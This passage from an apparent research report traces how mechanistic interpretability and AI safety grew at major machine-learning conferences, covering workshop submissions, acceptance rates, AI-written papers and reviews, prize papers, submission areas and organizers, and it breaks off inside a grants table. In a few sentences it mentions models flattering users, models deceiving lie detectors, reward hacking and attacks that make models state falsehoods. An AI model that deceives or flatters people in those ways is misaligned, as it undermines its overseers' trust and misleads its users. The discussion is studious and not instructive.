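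Roytburg and Miller's study can't replace that comparison. They excluded non-archival workshops, so a SoLaR paper is in their data only if it later appeared in one of the proceedings. They also pooled data from 2020 to 2025, which hides any change after the first workshop in December 2023. And co-authorship misses other kinds of influence. For example, a safety researcher who began testing models in Zulu after reading the jailbreak paper would have learned from the other community without co-authoring anything with its members.

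## How did mechanistic interpretability become a selective workshop?

The SoLaR organizers brought two communities together, and their most recent workshop had 25 papers. The workshop on mechanistic interpretability has a single technical subject, how neural networks compute their outputs. Its submissions grew from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026. The organizers accepted 65 percent of submissions in the first year, but in 2026 they had room in the poster hall for only about a quarter, close to the share that main tracks accept.

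### From a social event to 801 submissions

Researchers who study how language models work internally already had places to meet before 2024. BlackboxNLP, a workshop series on interpreting language models, began years earlier, and BlackboxNLP (2026) announced its ninth edition, at a language-processing conference in Budapest. In the spring of 2024, Sarti and Prakash's *Mechanistic Interpretability Social* invited people at ICLR to an informal gathering about reverse-engineering transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

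The first workshop named for mechanistic interpretability at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. When announcing it, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the seven organizers, called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy, meaning that the workshop resulted from academic respect the field had already earned. Organizers have a reason to present their field as established, and Nanda also hoped the workshop would help the field grow. Still, his remark is a reason not to assume that the workshop made the field respectable.

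The organizers wanted to bring together researchers in industry and academia, who, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), were working in fairly separate circles with slightly different notation and terminology. The speakers, drawn from both groups, were David Bau, Asma Ghandeharioun and, by video, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The prizes totaled $1,750, compared with $100,000 at the 2022 safety workshop, and winning one did not require writing about existential risk.

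| Workshop | Submissions | Accepted | Rule on papers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 | 93 | Under review allowed, already accepted barred |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | | Under review at NeurIPS welcome |
| ICML 2026 | 801 | About 200 in person, plus virtual posters | Already accepted to the ICML main track welcome |

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the 2025 workshop drew more than 600 people. Its twelve organizers included five of the seven from 2024.

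Some of the growth after that came from people using AI to write papers. The program chairs of the 2026 workshop read hundreds of abstracts and often could not work out the main claim, even after three readings. They ran all three years' submissions through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a passage reads as if a language model wrote it, and found that such writing had become more common. Pangram's results don't show whether authors used AI for the research itself or only to improve their English.

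The chairs also found that 24 percent of the 2026 submissions had a single author, up from about 9 percent in 2024. One person was first author on six papers. Solo papers, and papers by people who were first author on several, seemed more AI-written than average. The growth in submissions therefore overstates the growth in the number of people in the field, although the chairs did not estimate by how much.

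### One in four, or fewer?

In 2026, ICML gave the workshop roughly 200 places for in-person posters. The area chairs considered more papers than that good enough, so the organizers accepted the rest as virtual posters. An early remark put the acceptance rate below 20 percent, but that is too low, since it would mean at most 160 accepted papers.

If in-person posters filled the 200 places, they made up about 25 percent of submissions. The rate rises to 27 percent without the 59 papers that the program chairs rejected before review for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references. It rises further if virtual posters are counted. "About a quarter" is therefore accurate for papers presented in Seoul but too low for all accepted papers.

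This acceptance rate looks similar to that of ICML's main track, which has accepted a little over a quarter of its submissions in recent years, as ICLR's did in 2026. A similar rate doesn't mean the standard is the same, for several reasons.

Most importantly, the workshop and main-track submission pools differ. Because workshops take short, unfinished work, authors lose little by submitting something weak. The 2026 chairs found that papers that read as heavily AI-written were accepted much less often than those that read as human-written. A researcher with a sound, clearly written paper therefore probably had a much better chance than one in four. However, some of the competing papers had already passed ICML's main-track review.

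Reviewers also do less at a workshop. The 2026 organizers took five weeks from deadline to decision, about a third of the time ICML's main track takes. Reviewers are not expected to read the appendices of a four-page paper, where authors often put experimental details. A four-page paper may merit acceptance for a promising idea, while a full paper also needs the control experiments that would persuade a skeptic.

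Some of the reviews also appeared to be AI-written. In 2024 nearly all of them read as human-written. In 2026 Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-written in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17 percent of reviews in full. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received both AI-written and human-written reviews. The AI-written reviews rated these papers 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, but it suggests that careless authors can benefit from careless reviewers.

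The final choices still seem to have favored careful writing. In more than 90 percent of the spotlight papers, which the organizers singled out as the best, Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text.

The workshop became selective mainly because submissions rose more than fivefold while the number of in-person papers only doubled. The organizers may also have raised their standard, but the acceptance rate can't show whether they did.

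### Why admit papers that ICML had already accepted?

In 2024 the organizers refused any paper that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. Authors could submit work still under review or work they had shown at another workshop. This is the usual rule, and it saves the limited places for results people have not yet had a chance to see.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) kept about the same page limits, at four or nine pages, and welcomed papers under review for NeurIPS. The organizers promised to take an "expansive view" of what helps the field. They asked only that a paper help people better understand networks from their internal states.

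By 2026 the organizers had dropped the old restriction for ICML papers. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) is open to work at any stage, including papers already accepted to the ICML main track. The organizers said this was because the workshop was non-archival. That can't be the whole reason, since the 2024 workshop was non-archival too.

The new rule was easy to use because workshop papers were due on 8 May, eight days after ICML announced its main-track decisions and two days after the NeurIPS deadline. That left enough time to submit the same work again.

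The change makes most sense if the workshop had become the field's regular meeting. People who travel to Seoul for one subject want to see its best recent work in one place, whether or not ICML has also accepted it. At the main conference, a paper's poster might be up for a couple of hours among hundreds on other subjects. At the workshop, where most people are specialists, its authors are more likely to meet someone who has tried the same method and found a problem with it.

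Giving in-person places to main-track papers disadvantages newcomers. Each main-track paper that takes one of the 200 places moves another paper to the virtual tier, and the displaced paper's author is more likely to be a student with no other reason to be at ICML.

As with Agents in the Wild, the new rule also means that a paper on both programs may have reached the main track first.

### What the 2024 prize papers found

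The organizers gave three cash prizes and two honorable mentions in 2024. These five papers are a good sample of what specialists admired that year, but they can't represent the whole program of 93.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Kiho Park and colleagues, won first prize. A language model represents words as long lists of numbers, or points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers had often found that a simple contrast, such as male and female, corresponds to a direction in that space. Park and colleagues extended this mathematically to concepts with more than two values. They derived that the values of a category such as "mammal, bird, reptile, fish" should lie at the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and that the difference between a bird and a mammal should be perpendicular to the direction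 for "animal". They tested this on more than 900 related concepts in Google's Gemma model, and the geometry largely matched.

The second prize went to Xinting Huang, Madhur Panwar, Navin Goyal and Michael Hahn for a tool called InversionView, according to Saarland University's *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024). InversionView takes the activity in one part of a network and uses a second, trained model to generate other inputs that would produce nearly the same activity. A person then looks for what those inputs have in common. If they are all about different things but contain the same letter exactly four times, that part of the network is probably storing a count. The part has discarded any information that varies freely among the inputs.

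Claudia Shi and colleagues took third prize for testing whether circuits, such as the one for names in GPT-2 small, are what researchers say they are. They turned the definition of a circuit into statistical tests:

- The circuit alone should do the task as well as the whole model.
- Removing the circuit should destroy the model's ability to do the task.
- The circuit should contain no unnecessary parts.

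They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a small model by hand behaved as they should, but those discovered in trained models, including the name circuit, met the criteria to varying degrees. A published circuit may therefore be a useful approximation of what a model does without fully explaining it.

Aaron Mueller's paper, which received an honorable mention, describes a logical gap in the most common kind of experiment, in which researchers change a component to see whether the output changes. If two components can each produce the right answer alone, changing either one has no effect because the other takes over, so researchers wrongly conclude that neither matters. Mueller also pointed out that changing one component may not change the output, even if that component affects a second one and the second affects the output.

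The other honorable mention went to a method for grading the features that sparse autoencoders find. These tools are hard to evaluate on ordinary text because nobody knows which features a language model uses. Adam Karvonen and colleagues used models trained on records of chess and Othello games. For these models, researchers can list in advance many of the features that a good tool should find, such as a knight on a particular square, and count how many it recovers.

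Three of the five papers checked the field's own methods, and none was mainly about preventing a particular harm. All five count as safety research under the narrow definition used for counting workshops, because they study how models work inside, but none would count if the definition covered only work on dangerous behavior.

### Null results, software and explanations

The 2024 organizers also asked for contributions that are hard to publish as ordinary papers, such as rigorous negative results, software, datasets, coding tutorials and clear explanations of badly explained ideas. They suggested position pieces on basic questions such as what a "feature" is.

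Negative results are especially valuable in mechanistic interpretability because researchers can easily fool themselves. An explanation of a network is partly interpretation, and a researcher who looks through thousands of components will find some that seem to fit. The organizers asked directly about such "interpretability illusions" and whether explanations that looked right would survive stricter tests. If researchers publish only their successes, other groups will waste months on methods that someone has already found inadequate.

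Free packages such as TransformerLens give students the code they need to examine a model by recording its internal activity and changing it partway through a calculation. The workshop's organizers credited tutorials and these packages with much of the field's rapid growth, and planned a hands-on session with TransformerLens.

Researchers then built shared tests. ICML's poster list for a 2025 workshop includes *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, which has 23 presenters. The benchmark compares methods for finding circuits and for locating specific information in a model. In its tests, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's own neurons for locating information. This result was discouraging because many groups had spent years on sparse autoencoders, and it added to an argument about what the field should try to do.

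### Pragmatic or ambitious?

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 program around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Researchers with ambitious aims want to reverse-engineer networks as completely as they can, and expect practical uses to follow. Pragmatists start with a problem, such as detecting when a model is lying, and use whatever knowledge of its internals helps. The research institute EnCORE held a meeting in San Diego that February with a Google DeepMind talk called "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" on the program.

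The 2024 list of discussion topics already showed this disagreement. The organizers acknowledged the criticism that researchers choose easy, artificial tasks, and asked whether interpretability could win a "fair fight" against simpler methods. For example, a developer might want a chatbot to stop flattering its users. An interpretability researcher might find the internal activity that goes with flattery and suppress it. The developer could also train the model further on examples of frank answers. If the extra training works equally well and costs less, understanding the model's internals hasn't helped the developer with this problem.

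Pragmatists can argue that such contests make the field more rigorous, because an explanation that helps someone predict or change a model's behavior has passed a test that an attractive diagram has not. They can also point to the uneven results for discovered circuits. If researchers can't be sure they have fully explained how a small model fills in a name, they are a long way from fully explaining leading models, and developers need ways to supervise those models now.

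The best reply is that someone who understood a model's whole mechanism could notice a hidden aim without knowing in advance what to look for. A detector for lies, by contrast, depends on examples of lying, and a more capable model might deceive people in ways those examples don't cover. Practical tools also tend to come out of basic research, so a field that funds only what works this year may have fewer tools later.

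The main question is how useful a partial understanding of a model is. If it gets steadily more useful as it grows, the two sides can share most of their work. If a safety guarantee needs a nearly complete understanding, then tools that find most lies may give developers false confidence, and the ambitious program is necessary even though it is slow. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports the pragmatists on what the methods can do now, but it is much less informative about what they could eventually do.

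People in the related field of explainable AI, which tries to give users reasons for a model's decisions, have had a similar argument. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) traces a position paper at ICML 2026 back to a workshop that Srinivas and five others organized at NeurIPS 2023. The workshop contributed to the paper by getting its organizers to work together, which did not require any of its accepted papers to be published elsewhere.

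### Workshops on neighboring questions

The 2024 organizers had asked whether findings about language models would hold for images, audio or proteins. In 2025 eight researchers took up the question for images with *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a workshop at CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference. None of them had organized the ICML workshop, so the subject was spreading beyond the people who had started the series.

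In 2025, NeurIPS held a second interpretability workshop, *CogInterp*, on the same day as the main one. Its organizers borrowed from cognitive science, in which researchers infer what goes on in a mind from how a person or animal behaves. According to the NeurIPS schedule, they wanted to describe the steps of a model's reasoning at a level between test scores and individual components. For a model that adds numbers, they would ask which method it uses before asking which neurons carry it out.

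No workshop on NeurIPS's 2026 list has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, but two are mainly about interpretability. The organizers of *Interpretability as a Science*, scheduled for Sydney on 11 December 2026, want more rigorous foundations for understanding language models. Several people from the earlier series are listed as presenters, including Mor Geva, Fazl Barez and Stefan Heimersheim. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped organize the safety workshops of 2016 and 2017, is also listed.

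NeurIPS's *Interpretability for Discovery* (2026), scheduled for Atlanta a day later, instead aims to gain scientific knowledge from models. A model that predicts how proteins fold or how stars evolve may have learned a pattern that no scientist has noticed, and researchers might discover it by examining the model. This work uses the same methods as safety research and may improve them. But because its purpose is scientific, a growing number of interpretability workshops is weaker evidence of growing interest in safety than it would have been in 2022.

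### Does the subject need its own conference?

The 2026 program chairs calculated that two more doublings would bring the workshop to about 3,200 submissions, roughly what ICLR received in 2022. It would still rely on volunteers and last only one day.

The organizers of a separate conference could book enough space for every good paper and spend longer on reviews. They would also no longer need an existing conference's permission each time. A field of this size can't count on that permission, because chairs such as Neu and Paquette sometimes prefer a new team to an established one.

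The case for staying is that interpretability researchers need other people to use their results. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno argued in their abstract that the subject matters to anyone who has trained a neural network. Someone who builds models may drop in on an interpretability workshop at ICML, but probably wouldn't travel to a conference only about interpretability. It would also take years for employers to value papers from a new conference as much as those from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and students would be hurt most in the meantime.

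Good interpretability papers can already get into the main tracks. Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak's paper on a fast interpretability method for transformers was a spotlight at ICML 2026, placing it in the top 2.2 percent of submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026). Researchers who can publish there need time together more than they need new proceedings. The projected size is also uncertain, because the count of 801 includes many papers written largely with AI, and stricter rules could quickly reduce that number. The program chairs suggested publishing the authors' names on every submission after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does.

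For now, researchers are adding smaller, standalone meetings. NEMI (2026), the third New England workshop on the subject, took place at Boston University in August, with graduate students from the region especially welcome. IPAM's week-long *Foundations of Interpretability*, for mathematicians and computer scientists, ran at the end of that month. Another week-long seminar, Dagstuhl's *Mechanistic Interpretation of Generative AI Models*, is scheduled for October 2027. These meetings give specialists more time for discussion than a crowded one-day workshop does, and participants can still submit their papers to ICML.

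## When did safety and alignment become listed submission areas?

Each conference lists interpretability and safety in a different place among its main-track subjects. ICLR has listed safety in its calls for papers since at least 2021. NeurIPS listed it in 2021 and dropped it in 2026, and ICML added it for 2025. None of the calls in the table below mentions alignment, but ICLR's submission form included the word by 2026.

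### What the calls listed

| Conference | Year of call | Heading | Examples under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2021 | Social aspects of machine learning | AI safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability |
| NeurIPS | 2022 | Social aspects of machine learning | The same, plus human-AI interaction and ethics |
| NeurIPS | 2023 and 2025 | Social and economic aspects of machine learning | Fairness, interpretability, human-AI interaction, privacy, safety, strategic behavior |
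| NeurIPS | 2026 | Socio-technical aspects of AI | None |
| ICML | 2021 to 2024 | Trustworthy machine learning | Accountability, causality, fairness, privacy, robustness |
| ICML | 2025 | Trustworthy machine learning | Causality, fairness, interpretability, privacy, robustness, safety |
| ICML | 2026 | Trustworthy machine learning | The same, plus reliability |
| ICLR | 2021 | Societal considerations | Fairness, safety, privacy |
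| ICLR | 2022 | Societal considerations | The same, plus interpretability |
| ICLR | 2024 to 2027 | Societal considerations | Fairness, safety, privacy |

In 2021 NeurIPS put "AI safety" first among its examples of social aspects, a year after adding the subject to its form. The term stayed first in 2022. The 2023 list, copied on the IEEE Information Theory Society's website as *NeurIPS 2023*, has "safety" in fifth place. The move probably means little, because the chairs had put the examples in nearly alphabetical order. Dropping "AI" made the term a little vaguer, since "safety" can also mean preventing robots from injuring people. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* uses the same wording.

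NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* replaced 12 topics with 21 and no longer lists safety. Fairness, privacy and interpretability are gone too, so the chairs were not singling out safety. The most likely explanation is the new format. In 2025, every topic came with examples in parentheses, and safety was one of those examples. Almost no topic in 2026 has any. A paper on deceptive language models could now reasonably fit under language models, deep learning, socio-technical aspects or human interaction.

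By the narrow definition, NeurIPS accepted as many safety workshops for 2026 as it had in 2024, although these calls alone would suggest that it took up safety in 2021 and lost interest in 2026.

ICML was the last of the three to name safety. Its calls for 2021 to 2024 listed the same five examples of trustworthy machine learning. For 2025, ICML removed accountability from the list and added interpretability and safety. The new call was public by 20 December 2024, when Lacoste-Julien (2024), in *[CFP] ICML 2025 Call for Papers (deadline January 30th AOE)*, announced it to a mailing list.

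The chairs may have added safety because of ICML's recent workshops, or simply as part of a general update. Less than five months before the call, ICML had hosted a workshop on the next generation of AI safety and, a day later, its first on mechanistic interpretability. The call included both subjects. But the chairs also revised much of the rest of the list, giving evaluation, machine learning systems and reinforcement learning their own headings, and those changes had nothing to do with safety workshops.

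Adding safety also stretched the heading. TrustworthyML, a website for researchers in that area, leaves safety out of its definition of trustworthy machine learning.

ICLR has changed its wording least. It already listed safety in 2021 and may have done so earlier. The topic list on its 2019 website includes safety, but ICLR could have updated that page later. The main change was where ICLR listed interpretability. The 2022 call included it twice, as a societal consideration and on a separate line about interpreting what models have learned. An early copy of the 2024 call, IEEE Information Theory Society's *The Twelfth International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR)*, still has both, but ICLR's own 2024 page has only the separate line.

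As a result, the same interpretability paper would have fallen under a social topic at NeurIPS in 2025, under trustworthiness at ICML and under interpretability at ICLR.

ICLR and NeurIPS both listed safety as a submission area before the ML safety workshop of December 2022, so that workshop can't be why they added it, though earlier workshops might be. At ICML, the first conference whose call mentioned safety came nine years after the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, so if the early workshops had any influence there, it was slow.

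### What the forms listed

Submission forms divide topics more finely than calls for papers do. ICML's 2026 call lists ten topics, but that year's accepted papers fall into 84 primary areas, according to a dataset on Hugging Face. One is "social_aspects->safety", which places safety under social aspects.

No ICML call in the table has a heading called "social aspects", so an author who reads about trustworthy machine learning in the call has to look for it under a different name on the form. ICML was using the label by 2022, when Georgia Tech's guide to its own research at the conference listed a session called "Theory/Social Aspects".

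ICLR's form and public call for 2026 also differ on alignment. The form's combined area starts with it, but the call does not mention it. Papers were due in September 2025, so the form had named alignment by then. A year later, the ICLR call for 2027 still did not mention it.

NeurIPS also changed its submission form before its call for papers, though only a year earlier. This order makes sense. Chairs write a call to attract papers, and a missing topic does little harm when the list is only a set of examples. They use the form to sort thousands of submitted papers, so they will notice if many authors submit alignment papers and have no obvious area to choose. A new area on a form is therefore probably better evidence that a subject has grown than a new word in a call.

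### Two papers at ICML 2026

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, by Peter Chen, Xiaopeng Li, Xi Chen and Tianyi Lin, was a spotlight paper at ICML 2026. It is about training language models on human preferences that can conflict, such as wanting an assistant to be helpful but also to refuse dangerous requests. Simply combining these aims into one score can make training unstable, and the model may balance them poorly. The paper's keywords include "AI Safety", and its primary area is large language models, under deep learning.

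*Dissect and Prune*, by Dahye Kim and colleagues, is about programs that detect AI-generated images. The researchers found that existing detectors are biased toward calling an image real, so they miss many generated ones, especially those that have been compressed or resized. They address this by removing the misleading features that the detector relies on. The paper's primary area is safety, though none of its keywords mention it.

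| ICML 2026 paper | Subject | Primary area | Safety in keywords? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-free Alignment | Training on conflicting preferences | Large language models | Yes |
| Dissect and Prune | Detecting AI-generated images | Safety | No |
| REALISTA | Attacks that make models state falsehoods | Safety | Yes |
| Beyond Reactivity | Guarantees about models' factual accuracy | Large language models | No |
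| Social Hippocampus Memory Learning | Agents that learn by sharing knowledge | Social aspects | No |

Both choices are defensible. A method for training language models does belong under language models, and detecting fake images helps counter serious harms such as fraud and propaganda. ICML's organizers seem to take a similarly broad view of safety, because their 2026 call for tutorials included "Safety, Machine Unlearning, Watermarking, and Fingerprinting" as a permitted topic.

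The other papers in the table show how much a paper's area depends on its authors' choice. REALISTA and Beyond Reactivity both deal with language models that make things up, but they appear under different areas. Social Hippocampus Memory Learning, which is about a technique in which several agents learn from one another, is under "social aspects", apparently because its authors took the heading to cover social behavior among programs. The heading mostly collects work on how machine learning affects people.

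### Why counts by area go wrong

All five papers are among the first 29 in the Hugging Face list, which is in order of submission number.

| Primary area | Papers among the first 29 |
|---|---|
| Large language models | 7 |
| Applications | 6 |
| Generative models | 4 |
| Probabilistic methods | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 |
| Social aspects: safety | 2 |
| Social aspects: general | 1 |
| Other machine learning | 1 |

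Two of the 29 papers are in the safety area and two have safety among their keywords, but only REALISTA is in both groups. A count by area can be about right even when it includes papers on other topics, because these partly offset the safety papers it misses.

The 29 papers can't show how large the safety area is. Two out of 29 is 7 percent, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 23 percent. These 29 are also the papers whose authors registered earliest, and those authors may differ from the rest.

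Counts by area also exclude some safety work for reasons other than the limit of one area per paper. Interpretability counts as safety under the narrow definition used here for workshops, but ICLR lists it as a separate topic. NeurIPS has tracks outside the main one for position papers and for evaluations and datasets, each with its own submission site, and does not let authors switch between tracks. A new test for dangerous abilities in language models could easily go to the evaluations track, and a count of main-track areas would then exclude it.

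The overcounting is worst where the area is broad. ICLR's combined area for 2026 includes one submission on attacking image-compression software so that pictures come out distorted, and another on training a shared model on many devices without collecting their users' data. Both are legitimate security or privacy research, but they have little to do with whether an AI system pursues the wrong goals.

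Changes in area labels also make it harder to compare years. If a conference adds "alignment" to an area that previously mentioned only fairness, safety and privacy, some researchers who train models on human preferences will submit their papers there instead of under language models. The area will then grow even if nobody does more research.

Keywords alone are not enough to identify safety papers. One of the 29 papers has the keyword "Activation Steering", a technique common in interpretability research that changes a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity. The paper uses it to make small models better at mathematics. Full-text searches can also mislead. ICML has required a statement on broader impact since 2024 and supplies a stock sentence about "societal consequences" that authors may copy, so a search for that phrase would find papers on almost anything. Judging each paper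 by its content is safer, as in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study that identified 2,328 safety papers.

ICLR releases all submissions, including rejected ones, so outsiders can calculate an acceptance rate for each area. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, so outsiders can count the accepted papers in ICML's safety area but can't tell how many were rejected. Even at ICLR, the rate for the combined area would be a poor guide to the rate for alignment papers, because papers on privacy and fairness could be accepted at much higher or lower rates.

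### What a named area changes

Listing a submission area should most directly affect who reviews a paper, and at some conferences it does. FAccT, the AI ethics conference, matches papers to reviewers using the areas that authors select together with the abstract. At such a conference, a missing area could send a paper to the wrong reviewers.

The three large conferences depend less on areas to match submissions with reviewers. In 2021 NeurIPS told authors that it might compare submissions with reviewers' past work, using the Toronto Paper Matching System. In 2025 it required every author to keep a complete publication list on OpenReview, partly for reviewer matching, and warned that it would reject submissions whose authors did not. The area matters more for choosing the area chair, at least under NeurIPS's 2026 arrangement.

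Listing safety as a submission area can't help if there are too few qualified reviewers. In 2025, ICML and ICLR both began requiring each submission to have a qualified author who would review other papers. This rule probably did more for safety than any listed area, because a rise in safety submissions now brings in reviewers who know the subject. However, ICLR counted people as qualified if they had published at ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML or an equivalent journal, and it exempted teams with no such member, so a group that had published only at workshops could submit papers without providing a reviewer.

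A named area also makes a subject more visible. A doctoral student whose supervisor doubts that alignment is a proper research topic can point to ICLR's submission form. Readers can filter accepted papers by area, which might give newcomers a place to start. These benefits are real but hard to measure, and they depend on the label being informative. At ICML 2022, for example, the "Theory/Social Aspects" session included a Georgia Tech talk about how quickly several reinforcement learning agents can learn together, rather than about AI's effects on society.

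Being listed doesn't make a paper easier to publish, since reviewers judge a safety paper by the same criteria as any other.

### Is safety a social question?

Listing safety under a social heading probably helped it at first. In 2021 this gave safety a place in the NeurIPS call beside fairness and privacy, which already had many researchers. Safety could be listed without first having enough papers to justify its own heading. The grouping also makes some sense, because researchers in all three areas ask what a system might do to people, while most of the other topics are about how to make systems work.

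That same logic now makes safety papers hard to place, because headings like "optimization" and "reinforcement learning" sort papers by method, while "safety" sorts them by purpose, and every paper has both. Chen and colleagues had to decide whether their paper was mainly a way to train language models or a contribution to safety, and they chose the training method. Someone who studies reward hacking in reinforcement learning has the same choice. More technical safety papers are more likely to fit well under another heading, so the papers that remain under the social heading will tend to make safety look less technical than it is.

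Filing an alignment paper under social aspects may also lead to a worse review. Where area chairs handle one subject, the paper could go to someone who specializes in privacy law or fairness measures and has never trained a language model. An author who expects this has another reason to file elsewhere. On the other hand, a specialist in language models may be impatient with a paper whose main point is that a popular method is dangerous, and a chair used to thinking about harm could be more receptive.

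Researchers could partly test whether the grouping has hurt safety papers in review by using ICLR's public reviews to compare the scores of similar alignment papers filed under different areas. Without such a comparison, the case for this harm is plausible but weak, and much weaker than the case that the grouping has muddled the statistics.

ICML's call for papers, which has a heading for trustworthy machine learning, may be a better model than its submission form. Robustness, interpretability and safety are properties that engineers can try to build into a system, so technical authors might find that this heading suits their work better. A separate top-level area for safety and alignment would go further, but authors would still have to choose between it and language models. If they could name secondary areas, as NeurIPS allowed in 2020, they would not have to choose, and Chen and colleagues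 could have listed their paper under both.

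## Who organized and paid for the workshops?

Volunteers organize the workshops and have to find speakers, reviewers and any money they need beyond the free room, whereas program chairs can add a submission area by editing a form. Most organizers of the best-known safety workshops have worked at universities. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave much of the money in public grant records, but more of its money went to research, training and private meetings than to the workshops themselves.

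### Who was on the teams?

| Workshop | Organizers | University | AI company | Safety organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety 2022 | Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability 2024 | Fazl Barez, Mor Geva, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Kayo Yin, Neel Nanda, Max Tegmark | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability 2026 | Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee, Andy Arditi, Anna Soligo, J Rosser, Iván Arcuschin | 4 | 1 | 1 |

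The table counts each person once, by main affiliation at the time. It defines a safety organization as one whose main purpose is AI safety research, training or funding. These include CAIS, which Hendrycks directed, and the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, which Geiger leads. The table also includes Poseidon Research, a small independent laboratory that ICML's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* lists as Arcuschin's affiliation.

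University researchers held 11 of the 18 places, but some of them also had second roles. ICML lists Geva as an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University who was also visiting Google Research. Tegmark, a professor at MIT, is also president of the Future of Life Institute. If both were counted under their second roles, universities would have 9 of the 18 places.

All four organizer places held by company employees went to people at Google or DeepMind, which have the same parent company. Carlini worked at Google and Krakovna at DeepMind in 2022, and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, helped organize both interpretability workshops. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke at the 2024 workshop, but nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI helped organize any of the three workshops.

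SoLaR's first organizing team, in 2023, was larger and also mostly academic. NeurIPS lists twelve people: Usman Anwar, Su Lin Blodgett, Samuel Bowman, Alan Chan, Xin Chen, Yawen Duan, Kawin Ethayarajh, Jakob Foerster, Robert Kirk, David Krueger, Roberta Raileanu and Laura Ruis. Bowman is hard to classify because the organizers of another NeurIPS workshop that year listed Bowman as an associate professor at NYU who was also affiliated with Anthropic.

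These four teams had 30 places in total, and only Nanda held two. The teams that ran workshops on trustworthy machine learning overlapped far more. Five of the six people who ran the NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning in December 2022 had also run ICLR's socially responsible workshop that spring: Huan Zhang, Chaowei Xiao, Zico Kolter, Anima Anandkumar and Bo Li. ICLR also lists Dawn Song on the spring team, who connects that group to the ML safety workshop.

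Most of the ML safety team was also connected through work with Hendrycks, who names Song and Steinhardt as doctoral advisers in the talk announcement *ML Safety*. Steinhardt and Carlini had also helped Hendrycks write the 2021 agenda that set out the workshop's four headings. Only Krakovna had neither supervised Hendrycks nor co-written the agenda. The workshop was therefore largely run by one research group and its collaborators, who invited the rest of the field to work on their list of problems.

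Many of these people also ran workshops on other subjects. In 2022 NeurIPS listed Song as an organizer of a workshop on machine learning and blockchains, Bowman of one on human evaluation of generative models, and Ruis of one on language and reinforcement learning. Yoshua Bengio, who later helped organize Safe Generative AI, was on the teams for the workshops on climate change and AI for science.

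### Students and senior academics

The organizers of the 2024 interpretability workshop included two doctoral students, a research fellow, an assistant professor and a full professor. The 2026 organizers listed their institutions but not their titles, and none was a well-known professor. By then the workshop had run successfully twice, which may have reduced their need for a famous name.

The workshop on interpretability for vision was held at a different conference, CVPR, but its organizers' roles are better documented. Its organizers posted their plans on Manifund, a website where people publicly ask donors for money. Tamar Rott Shaham, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, was the primary organizer, and Yossi Gandelsman, a doctoral student at Berkeley, was the secondary one. The team also had three more doctoral students, another postdoctoral researcher and two senior members: an Oxford professor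 and a senior principal scientist at Adobe. Four of the junior members had already organized workshops at vision conferences.

Junior and senior researchers both benefit from organizing workshops together. Junior researchers meet the leading people in their subject by inviting them to speak. Senior colleagues also help them get a workshop accepted, because reviewers judge a proposal partly by its organizers.

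Workshops closer to AI ethics have involved people from a wider range of institutions. EvalEval, a NeurIPS workshop on evaluating generative AI, had organizers and contributors from Hugging Face, Cohere for AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and universities, and at least three were independent. Margaret Mitchell and Sara Hooker were involved in EvalEval and also took part in SoLaR panels.

### What does the conference provide?

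*NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) offers each accepted workshop one room with basic sound equipment, a panel table, poster boards, live streaming and five full conference registrations. A team with the maximum of eight organizers would not have enough free registrations for its own members, let alone for invited speakers.

NeurIPS does not pay travel costs for organizers or speakers. Organizers also have to pay for catering and for extra microphones and furniture, either themselves or through sponsors. Zamzmi and colleagues note that some past workshops raised outside money to bring in speakers.

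A workshop can still cost its organizers little money, because many speakers are already going to the conference and others can give their talks by video, as Olah did in 2024. The main burden is time. Organizers have to fill seven to nine hours of program, find reviewers for perhaps hundreds of papers and answer authors' questions, usually without pay. University researchers do this in time they could spend on their own papers, whereas a safety nonprofit can make it part of someone's job.

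### Grants, prizes and dinners

Workshop pages on the conferences' websites list organizers but usually not donors, so grant records are the best source on funding. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, publishes the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to it. Four of these grants concern the workshops or people who ran them.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Purpose |
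|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a robustness workshop and prizes at NeurIPS 2022 |
| FAR AI | After August 2023 | $166,500 | Alignment workshop before NeurIPS 2023 |
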